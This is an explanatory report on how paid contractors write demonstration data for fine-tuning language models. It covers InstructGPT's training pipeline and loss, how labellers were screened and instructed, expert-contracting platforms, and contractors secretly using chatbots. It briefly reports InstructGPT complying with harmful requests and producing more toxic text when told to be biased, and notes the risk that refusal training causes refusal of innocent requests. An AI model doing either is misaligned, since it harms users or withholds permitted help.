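# Contractor-written demonstrations as training data for language models

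## What a contractor-written demonstration is and how a model learns from it

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer for a language model to imitate. This report covers demonstrations whose answers come from paid people, usually contractors a developer hires through a vendor. These workers are called labellers, and they often judge model answers as well as write their own. A developer collects thousands of these pairs and trains a model to reproduce the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

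Before using demonstrations, the developer puts the model through a far larger training run, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of web pages and other writing. The resulting base model writes fluently on almost any subject, but nothing in that training favours a continuation that helps the person typing. Demonstrations are one way to train the model to produce helpful continuations. The standard published account of how they do this comes from OpenAI, which used them in 2022 to turn its base model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model called InstructGPT.

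### One prompt, two answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints several prompts with answers from both the base model, GPT-3, and a labeller. One prompt defines "serendipity" as events turning out happily by chance and ends with the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 produced three more definitions, including "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have," each followed by the same instruction. The labeller wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity."

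GPT-3's output is only strange if one takes the prompt for a request. As a stretch of web text, a definition followed by an exercise might well come from a vocabulary worksheet, and the next line of a worksheet is another definition with another exercise. The same thing happened with a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list. GPT-3 carried on with the recipe, giving the oven temperature and the baking time, where the labeller listed the ingredients. (InstructGPT, after all its training, still opened with the baking line before it got to the list.)

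So the labeller's sentence about Margaret and Tom trains GPT-3 to treat the prompt as a task and shows one acceptable form for the answer, a single sentence without preamble. It adds no vocabulary that GPT-3 lacked. Putting a few worked examples before the request can achieve some of this without any training. Labellers comparing answers from the largest models preferred InstructGPT's to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given such examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the whole procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

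### What the training formula measures

Models do not read or write whole words but tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one demonstration, the quantity that SFT makes as small as possible is the loss

```
L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here `x` is the prompt, `y` is the labeller's answer, `y_t` is the token at position `t` of the answer, and `y_<t` is all the tokens before it. `π` is the model, and `π(y_t | x, y_<t)` is the probability it assigns to the labeller's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum `Σ` runs over every position in the answer, and `log` is the natural logarithm. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability falls towards zero.

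In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the labeller has written "It is Paris", which we can treat as three tokens.

| Position | Labeller's token | Model's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 2 | is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | It is Paris | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.09, the chance that the model would produce exactly this answer, and the loss of 2.41 is the negative logarithm of that number. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.50, 0.95 and 0.80, the loss drops to 0.97. Developers commonly average the loss over all the tokens in a dataset, as described in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Each token then counts equally, so a long answer has more total weight than a short one.

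The largest contribution in the table comes from "It", even though that is hardly the important word. Suppose the model had put a probability of 0.60 on opening with "Paris" instead, which would have been a correct and shorter answer. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability minus one for the labeller's token, and the token's probability for every other token. Training therefore pushes the score of "It" up with a force of 0.80 and the score of "Paris" down with a force of 0.60. The correct short answer is pushed down harder than any other alternative because the model had rated it the most likely of them.

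Suppose the labeller mistakenly writes "It is Lyon", and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.01 at the last position. The loss is now 6.32, most of it from that word, and training pushes the model towards "Lyon" with a force of 0.99. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the written answer, so it is lowest when the model reproduces that answer, even if the answer is false or another would be more useful.

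Labellers make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues print an example with a news passage in which weekly jobless claims rise from 866,000 to 870,000. The labeller wrote that they rose from 860,000. A model trained on this passage and answer lowers its loss by reproducing the wrong figure.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, described this mismatch. It argues that maximising the likelihood of human text treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. This objective also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. The paper adds that the model always continues the labeller's words during training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its demonstrations.

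### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's developers did not rely on demonstrations alone. Their pipeline has three steps, and most later descriptions of assistant training start from it.

For the first step, about 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with the loss above. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, and OpenAI's customers wrote the other 1,430. Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers' prompts.

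The second step uses comparison data. For each of 33,207 prompts a labeller ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss for one pair is

```
−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )
```

where `y_w` is the answer that the labeller preferred, `y_l` is the other one, `r` is the reward model's score, and `σ` is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model is predicting a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. Unlike the SFT loss, this formula contains two answers, and an ordering of them is the whole of what it learns from.

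In the third step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts for which no human had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The demonstrations also influenced this step, because training started from the SFT model and the reward included a small penalty for drifting away from that model's probabilities. The researchers also shifted the reward model's output so that labeller demonstrations scored 0 on average.

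Developers collect demonstrations as well as comparisons because labellers can only rank answers that a model has already produced, and if a model never produces anything usable, they have nothing worth ranking. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted GPT-3 to answer questions by operating a text-only web browser, with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. A base model could not do this because it had never seen the format of a valid command. The team therefore recorded 6,209 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model on the commands they issued. The team could then collect 21,548 comparisons between finished answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10.

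Contractors can use a demonstration to show the model something new, and a comparison to mark one answer as better than another. This difference is why Nakano and colleagues doubted that demonstrations alone would make a model much better than the people who wrote them.

In InstructGPT, labellers rated the models trained against the reward model highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with worked examples, and plain GPT-3. The SFT stage also took very little compute. For the largest model, it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), compared with 60 for the reinforcement-learning model and 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

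### Training past the point of overfitting

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. Machine learning practitioners usually watch the loss on held-out examples and stop training when it begins to rise, which suggests that the model is memorising its training set. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models reached this point after one epoch. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because further passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose among the finished models by reward-model score, which had predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss had.

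The worked example suggests how this could happen. If "It is Paris" were now a held-out demonstration, and after many epochs the model put a probability of 0.95 on opening with "Paris" and only 0.02 on "It", the first token alone would contribute 3.91 to the held-out loss, up from 1.61. The model would be much worse by that measure, but a person reading its answer, "Paris", would see nothing wrong with it. The held-out loss measures how well the model predicts one labeller's wording, so it rises sharply when the model strongly favours a different wording. The InstructGPT researchers did not test this mechanism, but it is plausible and fits the direction of their result.

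Nakano and colleagues also report that the reward-model score usually kept improving after the held-out loss had reached its minimum, but they stopped training much sooner, at two, five and three epochs for their small, medium and large models. Sixteen epochs is therefore not a general rule, and InstructGPT did not follow it throughout. Its 16-epoch models served as the SFT baseline in the evaluations, while the models that went on to reinforcement learning started from a separate two-epoch run with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The researchers also tried one epoch for that starting point, and the choice did not seem to affect the final result much.

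### From behaviour cloning to written answers

Before language models, researchers in robotics and control recorded what a human operator did in each situation and trained a program to do the same, a technique known as behavioural cloning. SFT applies this technique to text. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) call their supervised step behavioural cloning and cite work by Bain and Sammut from 1995 for the idea of learning from demonstrations. WebGPT most closely resembles the original use in robotics, because its demonstrations consist largely of actions in an environment.

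OpenAI developed the training method behind InstructGPT through its work on summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues did not have to pay for demonstrations in 2020, because they used summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained. They paid labellers only to compare summaries. Wu and colleagues had no comparable supply for whole novels, and a labeller would have had to read an entire book to write a single example. They therefore cut each book into passages. Labellers summarised the passages, then summarised groups of consecutive summaries, and one model learned both tasks. The team estimated that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. InstructGPT then applied the same sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning to whatever customers typed, rather than to a single task.

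Other organisations soon assembled their own human-written sets, some without paying contractors. The software company Databricks had its employees write Dolly 15k, while OpenAssistant and the multilingual Aya project relied on volunteers. For LIMA, researchers at Meta and their collaborators took most of the answers from existing websites. Meta's Llama 2 and Hugging Face's No Robots used paid annotators. The table covers 2021 to 2024 and is not a guide to the data behind current models. Its sizes for the six later sets are approximate.

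| Set (historical) | Year | Size | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, from Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | 6,209 demonstrations | 56 contractors, across demonstrations and comparisons |
| InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 12,725 training prompts | About 40 contractors, across demonstrations and comparisons |
| Dolly 15k, from Databricks | 2023 | About 15,000 pairs | Company employees |
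| OpenAssistant, from LAION | 2023 | About 161,000 messages, prompts included | More than 13,000 volunteers |
| LIMA, from Meta and collaborators | 2023 | 1,000 pairs | Mostly users of public websites, the rest largely the researchers |
| Llama 2, from Meta | 2023 | About 27,500 demonstrations | Annotators hired through vendors |
| No Robots, from Hugging Face | 2023 | About 10,000 pairs | Paid annotators |
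| Aya, from Cohere For AI | 2024 | About 204,000 pairs in 65 languages | About 3,000 volunteers |

The size column counts different things in different rows. OpenAssistant's figure covers both sides of branching conversations. InstructGPT's includes many prompts that the researchers assembled by machine. A labeller would write one instruction with several worked cases, and the researchers recombined the cases into several training examples. The 12,725 prompts therefore come from a smaller number of separate pieces of writing.

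## How the writers are chosen, instructed and checked

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match what labellers write, so a developer shapes the result mostly by choosing the writers and telling them what to write. OpenAI documented both steps in some detail for InstructGPT. It found about 40 labellers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and the people who produce it, and selected them with a four-part test.

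### InstructGPT's screening test

The test focused heavily on sensitive text, which Ouyang and colleagues defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. The labellers would be handling whatever customers typed, including some controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted people who could recognise harmful output and were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups.

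The researchers first collected a set of prompts and answers, flagged the sensitive ones, and measured how often each candidate's flags matched theirs. Candidates then ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement on both tasks.

Candidates then wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6. A candidate could reach that average despite one poor answer, for example with four 7s and one 2.

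Finally, candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive material from many cultures, but it could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it relied on what candidates reported about themselves.

The researchers chose candidates using anonymised results. They describe the cutoffs as soft and the final choice as subjective, because nobody can score the last question objectively. They might have accepted a candidate who fell slightly short on agreement but had unusual cultural knowledge, although Ouyang and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

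Only one of the test's four parts involved writing, and it covered sensitive subjects. Yet labellers marked only 0.9% of the prompts in the demonstration set as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of those used to train the reward model. (These figures do not cover every prompt, because the labelling form changed during the project.) The test therefore suited ranking answers better than writing them, since writers mostly handled ordinary requests. It also did little to check accuracy, so a candidate could do well on all four parts and still miscopy a number from a news story, as the labeller did in the jobless-claims example.

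Of OpenAI's two earlier projects, the summarisation project involved labellers only in comparing summaries, while WebGPT's contractors also had to find answers on the web. Finding answers takes patience and some research skill, which a test built around sensitive speech would not have measured. InstructGPT kept the summarisation project's practice of close contact between researchers and labellers throughout the work.

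### What agreement with the researchers measures

Suppose the flagging test has 100 passages, 30 of which mock religious figures, and the researchers flagged none of those 30. One candidate shares the researchers' idea of what is sensitive but works carelessly and gets 20 passages wrong, so she scores 80%. Another reads every passage closely, but he comes from a place where mocking a prophet is a grave insult, so he flags all 30. He scores 70% and falls below the cutoff. The researchers would reject the more attentive candidate because he has the knowledge their final question was meant to find.

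An agreement score counts a considered objection to the researchers' judgment the same way as a mistake. Many disagreements are mistakes, and someone who misses obvious slurs or ranks gibberish above a good answer will produce bad data. The question about cultural groups is the only part of the process that offsets the preference for people who agree with the researchers.

The 75% cutoff was also fairly demanding, since candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers had agreed with one another. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, according to Ouyang and colleagues. The tasks differed, though, and the screening test may have contained clearer cases.

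Once hired, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two answers. Two very different situations could produce this rate. In the first, every pair of answers has a correct order and each labeller independently finds it 84% of the time, so two labellers would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs. More careful work would then raise agreement. In the second, the labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, so two of them would agree on 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, which is also about 73%. More careful work would not help in this case, because the labellers want different things.

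The available evidence mildly suggests that the screening did not produce an unusually like-minded team. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and these labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened team did. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team. If the test had removed most of the dissenters, the screened team would probably have agreed more. But the two groups may not have judged equally difficult pairs, and agreement within a group is not the same as agreement with OpenAI's researchers. A better check would compare the candidates who passed with those who failed, but Ouyang and colleagues give no information about the people they turned away.

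### The case for and against a small team

Nineteen of the labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The percentages are consistent with 18 people answering the nationality question, made up of four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Ten of the 19 had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate.

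Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Otherwise, those two regions account for seven of the 18. Just over half of the respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the published list has no South Asian category. Fewer than half of the team responded, so one or two more replies could have changed any of these figures noticeably.

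OpenAI kept the team small because the researchers wanted close communication with people who did the work full-time. They trained new labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Close communication mattered because the researchers kept amending the instructions, both when they proved confusing or inconsistent and as the researchers' own idea of what to measure developed. Forty people in one chat room can learn of a change the same day, but if a developer has thousands of part-time writers, some of them will be working from an old version.

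Ouyang and colleagues concede that the labellers are "clearly not representative" of the people who will use the model or be affected by it. They note, for example, that the labellers mostly spoke English and that the data are almost entirely in English. Even a random sample of this size from the whole population would miss some groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random team of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of its members.

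Hiring more writers solves this problem only if the developer recruits them differently. Ten thousand English speakers from the same two vendors would have the same bias as 40, with less random variation.

A drawback of this close communication is that researchers who settle every borderline case in a chat room pass on their own opinions along with their expertise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the researchers' preferences as well as those of the labellers, who were paid to work under the researchers' instructions. To save money, they also had a single labeller judge most comparisons, so where two labellers would have disagreed, the data usually contain only one opinion. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving some examples to several people to find such disagreements. They add that averaging may be the wrong way to settle them, for instance when a text mainly affects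 a minority group and the views of labellers from that group should count for more.

A small, well-briefed team makes sense for tasks on which informed people would agree, such as extracting course titles from a table. On questions about religion or politics, much of the team's consistency comes from whom OpenAI hired and how it briefed them, and a model trained on their answers will present one group's view as the normal one.

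### What the labellers were told to do

The labellers who wrote answers for InstructGPT saw the prompt but not the person who had sent it or the product in which the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

Labellers sometimes have to use judgement to infer the task, because customers did not always phrase their requests as instructions. A customer might paste the opening of a story about a frog and expect the model to continue it. The labeller has to recognise that continuing the text is right here, although it was wrong for the shopping-list prompt. The demonstration records this decision but not the reasoning behind it. If the labeller guesses wrong, the model learns to do a task the user did not ask for.

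Labellers skipped unclear prompts, which saved them from inventing a purpose for each one but left them few chances to show the model how to ask what the user meant. In the final evaluations, however, they were meant to reward such questions, because OpenAI's instructions listed asking for clarification as an example of helpful behaviour when a prompt is too confusing.

OpenAI also had labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data. In the final evaluations, labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues say they really care about.

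If a customer asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes, a labeller following the training rule has reason to write a lively one, but a labeller following the evaluation rule should mark down a model that produces the same text. The researchers knew about this conflict, but putting harmlessness first in training would have required them to decide which requests a model should refuse, and they left that for later work. They pointed out that the acceptable risk varies between applications and that a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

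The finished model behaved much as the training rule would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues think its greatest limitation is that it usually does what the user asks, even when this could cause harm. When they instructed it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The later training against a reward model also contributed to this behaviour, but the labellers who ranked answers for that stage were working under the same priorities.

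The evaluation instructions were more specific about trade-offs. Labellers were normally to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. Labellers were also told not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American one. If a prompt asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer corrects the false premise.

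All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, though labellers who found them confusing may have been less likely to fill in the survey or stay in the job. Clear instructions can also have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect this is partly why the model sometimes hedged on simple questions.

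### Experts, AI interviewers and monitoring software

When an evaluation required knowledge that InstructGPT's labellers lacked, OpenAI generally told them to skip it. Developers now pay for people with that knowledge. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that recruit specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. The best known is Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment service and turned to training data after AI developers kept asking it to find professionals. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

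The Verge and New York Magazine followed an applicant they call Katya, a former content marketer, in a report published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). An advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour led her to a video interview with an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

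People were still writing demonstrations for pay, but under conditions quite unlike those of the InstructGPT team. Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The work stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. A writer in this position has to infer what the customer wants as well as what the imagined user wants.

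Interviews conducted by AI let a company assess far more people than a few researchers could. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes AI interviewers that assess the technical depth of an answer but also count filler words, measure speaking speed and try to judge from a candidate's cadence how logically they think. That last inference is doubtful, because a hesitant speaker can write very well, and people interviewed in a second language may pause more often however well they reason. OpenAI at least scored its candidates on a sample of the work they would be doing. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a poor test can reject as many people as a good one. On Reddit, Bianet also found people with doctorates who had failed the interview and could see no pattern in who passed.

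Advertised pay varies widely by profession. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a video editor found a job paying up to $45 an hour, while Mercor offered poets as much as $150 and dermatologists as much as $250. These are top rates, and contractors may not work many hours at them. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), originally a New York Times story, puts Mercor's payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. If it pays that much every day, the average contractor receives about $930 a week, equivalent to about 21 hours at $45 an hour or nine at $100.

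The hours are also unreliable. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, whose project cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled its workforce. She went from 20 paid hours a week to three in total over her last two weeks, and spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page, hoping for a task. Contractors have also accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them other work at a much lower rate, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

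By Victoria's account, her project also ran on a chat channel, but the team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some had posted notices telling workers not to message them. OpenAI had kept its team small so that writers could get quick answers from someone who knew what the developer wanted. Victoria describes only one project, but her account shows how a large operation can lose that. Credentials do not make up for the loss, because even an experienced lawyer may have to guess whether the client wants a two-line answer or a memo.

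Mercor requires contractors to install a time tracker, which the company uses to check that they are working during paid hours and not handing the work to an AI. Bianet reports that in April 2026, after a security breach at Mercor, workers filed class-action suits over the exposure of their recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. In the same month Scale AI, one of InstructGPT's two sources of labellers, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive monitoring.

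### Labellers who let a chatbot write for them

A developer that pays for a human-written answer may receive a chatbot's answer instead. The developer's model then learns another model's wording and mistakes, while the developer believes it is learning from a person. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarise a text. They based the estimate on a text classifier and a record of keystrokes.

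That estimate is now out of date. Xu and Malkin (2026) collected newer data for *A Penny for Your Prompts* in July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy on either MTurk or Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. Their software recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted.

They suspected a participant of using a chatbot if the person had copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, counting only passages of at least ten words to exclude small edits. They also suspected anyone who pasted text at least once for every open-ended question or admitted to using AI. The table gives their results.

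| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | None |
| 5 minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The very large gap between the two platforms is the study's firmest result. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did, so some of the MTurk answers may have come from a coordinated operation. On Prolific, the request not to use AI coincided with a fall from four people using it to none, which looks like an effect but could easily be chance.

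Disabling copy and paste had mixed results. Suspected chatbot use on MTurk fell, but this may be partly because Xu and Malkin could no longer look for pasted text, which had been their best evidence. 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Some of them evidently wrote so little because they could not paste a chatbot's answer. Another 13.7% left no keystroke record, which suggests that they had tampered with the page.

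None of these percentages is an estimate for people who write training data. Xu and Malkin's participants earned $1.25 for a five-minute survey and had no contract to lose. A specialist paid $100 an hour has more reason to follow the rules, but also does much longer tasks, on which a chatbot saves more effort.

There is direct evidence that some training contractors use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this reason. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that 404 Media interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two knew of such dismissals, and one of the two described this as common. 404 Media also saw a document indicating that some projects involve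 more than 10,000 people. Mercor, which had employed two of the three contractors, confirmed that its contracts ban the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Much of the work was rating answers, and none of the sources could give a rate, so the report shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

Reviewers on these projects may not use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable. Xu and Malkin draw a similar conclusion from earlier research, particularly about short texts. Reviewers instead look for an overall pattern that includes repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. The survey data support some of this. Suspected chatbot answers were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and more similar to one another in meaning. Speed looks like a worse clue, because participants suspected of using a chatbot took a median of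 about ten minutes over the survey and the rest took about six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The guidelines also forbid reviewers to tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, because the contractors could then learn to hide it. This leaves an honest writer who uses em dashes with no way to answer the accusation. Writers who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to avoid anything that resembles a chatbot's style, so the check may also influence how they write the demonstrations.

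Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers record keystrokes and look for pasted text, which works well for short surveys. They doubt that anyone would retype a chatbot's answer, because that would take as long as completing the survey honestly. This reasoning does not apply to demonstrations. On a task meant to take hours, retyping an answer is far easier than composing one, and a contractor paid by the hour loses no money by typing slowly. A screen recording would expose a chatbot open in another window, but not one on the contractor's phone.

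These checks also miss people who do the work themselves but do it badly. A contractor who has trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Their keystrokes would still look human. A developer could detect this by giving the same comparisons to several labellers and looking for people who disagree with everyone else. But that multiplies the cost of each judgement, and it is again hard to tell a bad labeller from one who sincerely disagrees.

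## Where the prompts come from and how gaps in coverage are found

Even a careful, honest writer only shows a model how to handle the prompts that the developer supplies. If no demonstration answers a request to make a stiff letter friendlier, the model has to generalise from its other examples. Developers sort prompts into categories, such as summarisation, brainstorming or questions with a false premise. A set of demonstrations has good coverage if it represents the categories that the model will receive in use.

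### Why labellers wrote most of InstructGPT's prompts

The obvious source of realistic prompts is the people already using a model. OpenAI had plenty of these prompts because customers were sending text to GPT-3 through its API, the service that lets other companies' software call the model. But these customers had adapted to a model that continues documents. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this with made-up prompts. To get a passage simplified, a GPT-3 customer might explain that a second grader had asked what it meant, paste it in, and end with a line beginning "I rephrased it for him" for GPT-3 to complete. An InstructGPT customer could just type "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

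Customers rarely sent GPT-3 direct instructions, presumably because it handled them badly. The researchers therefore had few instructions for labellers to answer, and customers had little reason to send more until OpenAI had a model that could follow them. To get started, the researchers asked the labellers to write prompts as well as answers.

Some of these prompts were plain, meaning a labeller could think up any task but was reminded to keep the tasks varied. For user-based prompts, OpenAI drew on its API waiting list, where applicants had described what they wanted to do with the API. One labeller reduced the applications to vague tasks that identified nobody, and labellers then wrote prompts to match. For a few-shot prompt, a labeller wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and the right answer for each.

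The researchers could build five training examples from a few-shot prompt with five tweets. Each example asked about a different tweet and showed the other four with their answers. This produces more data with little extra work, but it only adds practice at one task, because all five examples contain the same instruction and every answer is "Positive" or "Negative".

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts directly to a model, and they now had a reason to write instructions. The researchers used these prompts in later datasets. Labellers still wrote most of the prompts in the demonstration set, and only 1,430 came from customers. Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used for reinforcement learning.

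The researchers also removed customer prompts that contained personal information, discarded near-duplicates by looking for long shared openings, and took no more than about 200 prompts from each customer. Without the last two rules, a company that sent the same template thousands of times could have filled the dataset with a single task. The 1,430 customer prompts came from roughly 870 customers, an average of 1.65 each.

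These filters could not correct for who the customers were. OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' contacts. The researchers also used only Playground prompts, because it was easier to get informed consent there, and excluded prompts from customers' finished products. People experimenting on a test page may well ask for different things from people using a finished product.

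### What customers asked for and what labellers answered

The labellers sorted customers' prompts into ten categories. The examples in the table paraphrase ones that the researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

| Prompt category | Example | Share of reward-model data |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Write an advertisement for a product | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | Who built the Statue of Liberty? | 12.4% |
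| Brainstorming | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next | 11.2% |
| Chat | Reply as a sarcastic chatbot | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | Make a formal text more light-hearted | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | Summarise a customer-service conversation | 4.2% |
| Classification | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 | 3.5% |
| Other | An unfinished or unclear request | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | Give the moral of the story supplied | 2.6% |
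| Extraction | List the place names in an article | 1.9% |

These shares describe the data for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues say the prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix, but they give no breakdown for the demonstrations. The mix of demonstration prompts could be quite different, because labellers wrote most of them, some in a format that yields several examples of one task.

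The labellers also marked certain properties of each prompt, and those figures, though incomplete, do allow a comparison.

| Property of the prompt | Demonstrations | Reward-model data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| Asks for a moral judgement | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ambiguous | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Asks for opinionated content | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Contains explicit constraints (other than on safety) | 25.6% | 26.3% |
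| Asks the model to continue a text | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Answer must use only the text supplied | 27.4% | 19.4% |

If these shares hold for the whole demonstration set, it contained about 115 sensitive prompts. It would have contained nearly 880 at the rate found in the reward model's data. About 38 demonstrations dealt with requests for a moral judgement. The comparison data may have made up for some of this shortage, since labellers ranked answers to many more sensitive prompts than they wrote answers for. But they could reward a tactful answer only if the model trained on demonstrations had produced one.

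Labellers' answers also differed in length, averaging 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Their own prompts were longer, however, averaging 437 tokens compared with 153 for customers' prompts. The few-shot format probably explains much of both differences, because the worked examples make a prompt long and the answer may be a single word. Almost half of customers' requests were for generation, yet most of the answers the model learned to imitate were a sentence or two long.

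The customers' prompts made up about 11% of the demonstration data, but going by these averages, the answers to them contained about 22% of all answer tokens. Longer answers usually carry more weight in training, so these prompts probably had more influence than their number suggests.

The prompts varied least in language. A classifier identified about 96% of the roughly 110,000 prompts across all the datasets as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true figure may be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. That leaves roughly 1,100 to 4,400 prompts in at least 20 other languages. Labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

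### When a gap in the data matters

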